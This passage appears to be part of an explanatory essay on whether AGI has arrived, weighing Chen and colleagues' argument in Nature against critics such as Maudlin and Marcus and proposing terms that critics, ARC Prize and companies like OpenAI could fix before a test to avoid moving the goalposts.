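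This is a good defence of giving up chess as a test, but critics could use the same argument to dismiss any pass. They could claim afterwards that 80 percent of specialised systems would also have passed, rather than 5 percent, which would make the pass weak evidence of generality. A critic needs support for the higher figure besides the fact that a machine passed. That support could come from a deliberately specialised system that also passes, or from a successful system that fails when the tester slightly changes the task.

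### The argument that AGI is already here

In February 2026 Chen and colleagues, four researchers at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They ask for the same evidence from a machine as from a person. In their view, AGI should not require knowing everything or making revolutionary discoveries, because nobody knows everything and few people make such discoveries. They point out that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, since we can't look inside their heads, and that no single test is conclusive.

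Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes the three levels of evidence used by Chen and colleagues. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best models have reached the first two levels, which is more than we usually require to consider a person generally intelligent. They wrote before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out, and the case based on performance has become stronger since.

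In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin challenged the comparison with people. He argues that drawing different conclusions from the same behaviour in a person and a machine is not bias. We can usually tell at a glance that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but we should look harder if we know many people make convincing fakes. In terms of the earlier calculation, hardly any people would reach the second level without general intelligence, but the share of non-general machines that would reach it is unknown and may be large.

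Maudlin also points out that an enormous table of stored replies could in principle hold any typed conversation without being intelligent. Behaviour therefore can't be conclusive evidence of intelligence, but it may still be strong evidence, because nobody could build such a table, and a real model that solves new problems in many fields must be doing more than looking up stored replies.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the computer scientist Quattrociocchi and two colleagues, Capraro and Marcus, say that the people announcing AGI, not their critics, have changed its meaning from flexible competence in new situations to high scores on benchmarks. Their criticism of benchmarks has merit, but definitions of AGI have differed from the start, so neither side can claim to be defending the original one.

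Some of their evidence is also out of date. They played down AI's mathematical results as isolated solutions found by recombining known techniques. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has since scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems.

A more specific objection is that Chen and colleagues' first two levels leave out abilities that almost every adult has. A model could win an olympiad medal and converse fluently without remembering anything from last week, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. Chen and colleagues might answer that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. That view is reasonable but hard to reconcile with their starting definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

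### What a fair critic would fix in advance

Critics can protect themselves against the charge of moving the goalposts by publishing their terms before anyone takes the test:

1. What they mean by AGI, including whether it requires a body and which people they will compare the machine with.
2. The tasks, or a rule by which an independent person will choose them later.
3. The pass mark, along with the scores of ordinary people under the same conditions.
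4. The setup, including tools, notes, time and cost.
5. How much preparation they will allow, and how they will check it.
6. What they will conclude if the machine passes.

ARC Prize did fairly well by this standard. It kept its definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, and it says it made clear at launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. It was less clear about the human baseline. Its claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so an ordinary person might well score below 100%. It also changed its policy on the setup in the machines' favour. In March it ruled out added software for official scores, but since September it has reported the adapted results alongside the standard ones.

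Chollet has also suggested when the series should end, writing in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a reasonable criterion in principle, but somebody would have to decide how long people must search for such tasks before concluding that none exist.

Gary Marcus committed himself more firmly in 2022, when he offered to concede if AI could do at least three of his five tasks, one of which is the cooking test, by 2029. He is less specific in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), where he calls the model's ARC result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He may be right, but he doesn't say how many problems or on which tasks, so it is hard to see what result would prove him wrong.

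Companies that announce AGI should also state beforehand which test setup they will use, what score counts as a pass, and which failures would make them withdraw the claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on GPT-6 Astra's score in the adapted setup, which was far higher than its score in the standard one. If OpenAI had stated these terms in advance, readers would have known how much the higher score supported the claim.
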